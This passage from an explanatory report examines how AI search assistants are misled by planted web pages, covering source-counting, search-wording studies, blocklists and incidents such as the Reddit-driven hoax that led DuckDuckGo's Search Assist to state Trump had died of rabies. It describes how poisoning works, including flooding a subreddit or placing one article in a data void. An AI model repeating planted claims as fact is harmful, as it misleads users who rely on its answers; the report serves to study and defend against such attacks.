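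In the probability model from the theory section, four independent pages would multiply the odds that a claim is true by 256. If all four copy one announcement, they multiply the odds by only four, as a single page would, because the other three would exist whether or not the announcement was true.

Repeating the question doesn't help. Mistral received the same question eight times, and its answers ranged from reporting no evidence of a capture to presenting the capture as settled fact.

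Claude handled the question better in the answer that GDI quotes. It reported the ministry's claim, then noted that every report it had found came from Russian state media quoting the ministry, and that it had found no confirmation from Ukrainian officials or from groups that map the front line. It counted original sources rather than pages, and it looked for confirmation from people who would probably have reported the event if it were real.

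Both habits are useful, but they work best against an operator who doesn't hide the link between sources. Sputnik and TASS named the ministry as their source, whereas the dealer's three pages about the tenant's alarm have no visible link to one another. A lack of other reports is also informative only on subjects that someone tracks, such as the front line in Ukraine, which analysts follow every day. Nobody tracks how long a Tarnbrook K2 lasts, so a lack of other reports about it isn't informative.

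### Searching with the claim's own words

People who search online to check false stories have the same difficulty. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which Americans judged recent news articles. They encouraged or required some participants to search online before judging. Six professional fact-checkers decided which articles were false or misleading.

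In all five experiments, searching made people more likely to rate a false article as true. The increase was between 5.7 and 7.1 percentage points in the first four experiments and 10.7 in the last. It persisted when people searched three to six months after publication, by which time more fact-checks should have been online. In one experiment, participants judged the same article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly rated it false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it true changed their answer to false.

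The last experiment used a browser plug-in to record what people typed and what Google returned. About 9% of queries were the article's headline or web address. For false articles, 77% of these queries returned at least one unreliable site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other queries. Excluding the article itself from the results lowered these figures to 57% and 18%.

One article warned of an "engineered famine" in the United States. When people's queries included the phrase "engineered famine," 63% of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with none when they used "famine" without "engineered." Reliable outlets write about famine but don't call it engineered, so adding that word selects for pages that share the article's view.

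Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 15 points in the last experiment, so it seems partly to have increased belief in articles whether or not they were true. The link to poor search results is also only a correlation, since Aslett and colleagues did not control what Google returned. In Scientific American's *How Search Engines Boost Misinformation*, Joel Breakstone of Stanford points out that searching had a stronger effect on articles the fact-checkers disagreed about. Some of the effect may therefore come from confusing articles.

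A smaller study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, found the opposite. Its 104 participants rated misleading videos less credible after searching online. They had already given the videos low ratings before searching, so many may have been looking for reasons to reject them.

No experiment here tested whether search agents make the same mistake, but they could, because an agent often builds its query from the user's question, which may already contain the attacker's phrase. The drop from 80% to 56.7% in the Latvian study suggests that neutral wording helps assistants too, though that study counted citations, not false claims. An agent could remove distinctive terms before searching, for example by asking about food supplies instead of an engineered famine. It could also search for the publisher instead of the claim. Breakstone has found that this habit, called lateral reading, can reduce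 belief in misinformation.

For the tenant's alarm, "Tarnbrook K2 replacement interval" is a better query than "K2 alarm lasts ten years" because the search is less likely to favor the dealer's pages over the manual. However, a dealer who anticipates this will write pages that match both queries.

### Lists of excluded sites

To test one remedy, GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites it must not use and compared 34 matched pairs of answers, with and without the list. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the answers without the list and one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 of 34 without the list and 13 of 34 with it.

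The list worked almost exactly as intended, but the answers didn't noticeably improve. A likely reason is that sites outside the list carried the same claims. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

NewsGuard reports a much better result in *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian Infection*, where adding two of its datasets to commercial models "completely eliminated" false claims in answers about a set of Russian falsehoods. NewsGuard sells this data. One dataset also describes known false claims, so the models may have had corrections to the claims in the test. Such a dataset helps against false claims that recur, but it gives no protection when a new one first appears.

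A blocklist's effect depends on which sources it includes. Blocking the whole Pravda network would have removed 1% of the hostile-state citations in the Latvian study. Blocking Russian state institutions would have removed far more, but Russia's foreign ministry is the best source for the Russian government's position. For such sources, naming the owner in the answer seems better than blocking them, though the assistants in the study rarely named the owner.

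Lists of hostile sites work best against operators who keep the same addresses for years. An attacker can register a new domain in minutes, and nobody will put the dealer's blog on such a list. Excluding sites from a data void may also leave the assistant with almost nothing to read. It should then tell the user that no reliable source has covered the claim, instead of answering from whatever remains.

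## Documented cases of planted stories in AI search answers

In June 2026 a search engine's AI feature showed users a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The story grew out of a joke on Reddit, and enough is public about how it spread to see roughly where checking failed. Audits count false answers across many questions but seldom trace one claim from the person who invented it to the AI's answer.

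### The rabies hoax

The joke came from r/poisonai, a Reddit group whose members post absurd claims in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* reports that the group began in January 2026 and has 45,000 members. The group's favourite story was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies on 5 June. Dozens of posts presented the death as real, according to the Romanian site Gândul's *Funcția AI a DuckDuckGo spune utilizatorilor că Trump și Vance au murit* (2026). One member shared a fake post in which Trump mourned Vance, and others scolded AI models for answering that Vance was alive.

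Within days, the story also included a claim that Trump had died, though accounts differ on who added it. The fact-checking site Mimikama, excerpted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), says Reddit users invented both deaths. Tom's Guide mentions only Vance's death in describing the group's posts.

The story of Trump's death then appeared on WKNA49, a website that looks like a local broadcaster's. Citing unnamed sources familiar with the situation, its 7 June article claimed that Vance had bitten Trump on purpose, on the advice of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who supposedly expected the bite to confer "superpowers".

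DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes a short answer above the search results, stated as fact that Trump had died of rabies. *DuckDuckGo's AI Assistant Claims Trump and Vance Have Died from Rabies* (The Western Journal, 2026) includes a screenshot in which a user asks when Trump died of rabies and Search Assist answers 7 June. The answer cited the WKNA article and an ABC News report. The ABC report was real, but it was about an Ohio man who had died of rabies, and it didn't name Trump or Vance.

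The AI assistant in the Brave browser also repeated the claim about Vance. The Russian-language outlet RTVI places that mistake before DuckDuckGo's.

Google's AI seems to have done better, but the evidence is weak. Futurism, which first reported the hoax, described members of the group complaining that AI models had dismissed the story of Vance's death as satire. RTVI quotes one such complaint about Google. The person who made it posts falsehoods for fun, and it concerns only the Vance story, so it doesn't show how Google's AI handled the story about Trump.

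DuckDuckGo admitted the mistake on Reddit. It later added that somebody had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist and that it had fixed the answer. It also said it would make updates for situations like this, but did not say what the updates would be.

Brave was less apologetic. According to Gândul, the company replied that search engines and AI systems are not oracles and that users should check the sources. It added that when fabricated articles circulate, results can reflect them until the context becomes clear.

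Brave's advice would have worked here, since anyone who opened the two links would have found one article about superpowers and another about somebody else. It would not help the tenant with the carbon monoxide alarm, because the dealer's pages look ordinary.

### Where the checks failed

WKNA was a second kind of source for the story. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) describes it as a fake news site that appears to run largely on AI, and several of its articles repeat the pranksters' jokes. If that description is right, the pranksters may not have had to write the WKNA page themselves.

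In 2023, World of Warcraft players joked on the game's subreddit about how excited they were for "Glorbo", a feature they had made up. A site called Zleague then automatically published an article about how much players were looking forward to it (Schneier, 2023, *Fooling an AI Article Writer*). All the site's listed authors were fake.

In the experiments, attackers had to supply every planted page. The Glorbo case suggests that sites that rewrite whatever is popular on a forum can produce some of the pages for real attackers. Articles on such sites may also get past defences aimed at forums. In the experiments on edited forum pages, blocking sites with user-written content kept the planted text out, but blocking Reddit would have left the WKNA article in place. A rule that favours news sites over forums could have moved the article up the ranking.

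People can make the same mistake about WKNA. A Tom's Guide article about weak source verification calls it "an official news channel". A machine-written summary in the OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* also refers to a news channel that spread the claim.

Next came the count. In the probability model from the theory section, each independent page that supports a claim multiplies the odds that it is true by four. Suppose a checker had the Reddit posts, the WKNA article and the ABC report in front of it, and counted all three as support:

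| Evidence | Multiplier if counted as support | Multiplier after checking |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on r/poisonai | 4 | 1, because members post such stories whether or not they are true |
| WKNA article | 4 | 1, because it repeats the group's story |
| ABC News report | 4 | 1, because it concerns another man |
| No report of the death from any major outlet | not considered | 0.01 |
| Combined | 64 | 0.01 |

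The 0.01 in the fourth row is a generous guess at the chance that a search of the major outlets would find no mention of a president's death more than two weeks after it happened. Even a checker that wrongly counted the first three rows as support would have ended up at 0.64, slightly less confident than when it started.

The check in the fourth row would have been the easiest to run. Trump is one of the most heavily covered people in the world, so a search for his name alone would have returned plenty of news from after 7 June in which he was alive. But a search for his death from rabies falls into a small data void within a well-covered subject. Before the hoax, no honest outlet had reason to write that Trump had not died of rabies, so the pages that best matched the question were the false one and a true one about a different death.

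Consensus defences should handle false support like the ABC report fairly well. If a model had read only that report, the right answer to the question about Trump would have been "I don't know", and RobustRAG would have discarded that answer. WKNA would still have been the only vote left. For the tenant, the equivalent would be a link to a fire service's general advice on alarms, placed beside the dealer's page. The fire service's name would make a figure seem more credible even though its page doesn't contain that figure.

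### What is reported and what is inferred

The text of the answer, its two citations and DuckDuckGo's admission are well established. Explanations of why Search Assist gave that answer are mostly guesses, because nobody outside DuckDuckGo has published a record of what the system retrieved.

Jezebel jokes that the WKNA article gave the AI its corroboration. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, blames partly a coordinated attack and partly the AI, which combined its sources badly and drew connections between them that didn't exist. RTVI, citing Dellinger's outlet Gizmodo, goes further and reports that the system treated the ABC article as confirmation.

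That may be what happened, but a more ordinary explanation is also possible. According to an April 2025 copy of DuckDuckGo's help pages, Search Assist always links to one or two sources. The search may have returned the ABC report because it matched the words "die of rabies", and Search Assist may then have listed it as a second link even though it contributed nothing to the answer. In that case, the model relied on one page although the reader saw links to two.

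DuckDuckGo could tell these explanations apart by rerunning the question without the ABC report. If the answer stayed the same, a single fake news article was enough to produce it. The incident would then resemble the experiments with one planted page more than those in which several planted pages supported each other.

It is also unclear whether Search Assist read the Reddit posts. Tom's Guide writes that Search Assist took its information from Reddit, but neither of the assistant's citations led there. The Western Journal attributes the result to the number of posts. That number could have mattered even if the assistant never opened Reddit, by bringing the story to WKNA's attention.

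The model that wrote the answer is also unknown. Dellinger lists five models behind DuckDuckGo's AI tools, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5.4 nano and Mistral Small 3. Several are small and cheap, so the incident is weak evidence of how a frontier model would have answered.

Training data is an unlikely cause, although the OECD summary mentions poisoned "training or input data". The answer linked to an article published less than three weeks earlier and gave the date from it. A search can pick up a new page within days, while a developer normally takes months to train and release a model.

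The press coverage has the same weakness as the hoax. Tom's Guide, Gizmodo, Jezebel, RTVI and The Western Journal all draw on Futurism's report, so their five articles amount to little more than one investigation. Futurism wrote that the AI feature "seems to have" been fooled, and some of the later articles left out that qualification. DuckDuckGo's admission is the best independent confirmation, because the company had a strong reason to deny the mistake if it could.

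### One page about hot dogs

The rabies hoax involved a group and a fake broadcaster, but in February 2026 a BBC reporter needed only one article to plant a story about his supposed talent for eating hot dogs. A reader's comment on *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as saying he got the claim into answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search tools.

One page was probably enough because nothing contradicted it. Newspapers don't track how many hot dogs journalists can eat, so the subject is a data void.

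The commenter who quoted the reporter had tried something similar on DuckDuckGo's free AI models, using a comment of his own. He found that the models favored retrieved text over what they had learned in training. This was one person's informal test, but it agrees with the experiments, in which a single planted passage changed many answers.

A YouTuber called Phillips fooled Google's AI with a method closer to r/poisonai's. The Daily Dot reports that he created a subreddit, described it as a community for true facts that would help AI, and filled it with nonsense, including a claim that the video game GTA 6 would have a button to make characters twerk. Google's AI apparently rejected the story about Vance, perhaps because that story was easier to check. Vance appears in the news every day, while hardly anyone outside the game's developer could rule out a feature in an unreleased game.

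All of these tests used harmless or silly claims, which probably made them less likely to succeed. A model can reject the rabies story, whatever the search results contain, because a bite doesn't give anyone superpowers.

### An error without an attacker

Several websites reported that Google had released a "Perspectives" update, which did not exist. They seem to have copied the error from one another, and no attacker is known. Perplexity, an AI search engine, repeated the claim and cited two of these sites.

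The two pages agreed only because they shared an origin, so to the assistant this looks the same as coordinated poisoning. A detector that checks for signs of an attack, such as several sites on one server, could easily miss this kind of agreement. Tracing the claim to its first appearance would work equally well in both cases.

Unlike the hot-dog story, this false claim had an obvious outside source to check it against, because Google announces its own major search updates. An assistant could have looked for the announcement and treated its absence as strong evidence against the claim. The sites could have done the same before they published.

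Google later changed its spam policy, which lets it demote or remove pages that break its rules. This makes planting such pages harder, but Google still has to find them, and a single low-profile article on a personal website is easy to miss. The policy also covers only Google's own results, so it doesn't affect an assistant that searches a different index or a site like WKNA that takes its stories from Reddit.

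### What incident reports leave out

These cases show that planted stories can reach users of real products, which the experiments on simulated search results could not show. They provide almost no evidence of how often this happens.

The members of r/poisonai have spread many other stories, for instance that Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, is now president. If the rabies story was the group's one success, its success rate was 5% if it made 20 serious attempts and 0.05% if it made 2,000. The same news reports would have appeared either way, because journalists rarely write about an assistant that answered correctly.

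People are also more likely to report absurd claims. Somebody will post a screenshot of a false answer about a president's death because it is funny and takes seconds to disprove. But people misled about the life of a K2 have no reason to report the answer, which looks like any other. The most damaging successful attacks may therefore be the least likely to appear in an incident database.

The reports also don't include a count of how many people the rabies answer misled. The recorded question was when Trump had died of rabies, and few people would ask that unless they already knew the joke or had seen it passed around. Some of the people who asked must have been checking whether the trick had worked.

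WKNA's article was dated 7 June, and press coverage began on 25 June. By 27 June, RTVI was reporting that DuckDuckGo had fixed the answer. The fix therefore took about two days from the start of the coverage, but the false answer could have been available for up to 18 days before that. A company that wants to catch such answers sooner can't rely on the press, which may never cover a false claim about an obscure product.

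The group continued to operate. In *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems*, Gray (2026) reported that it had 46,000 followers in August, slightly more than in June. Repeating the original question now reveals little about whether DuckDuckGo's updates work, because a search for Trump and rabies returns numerous articles explaining the hoax. A fair test would need a new false story that no journalist has written about yet.
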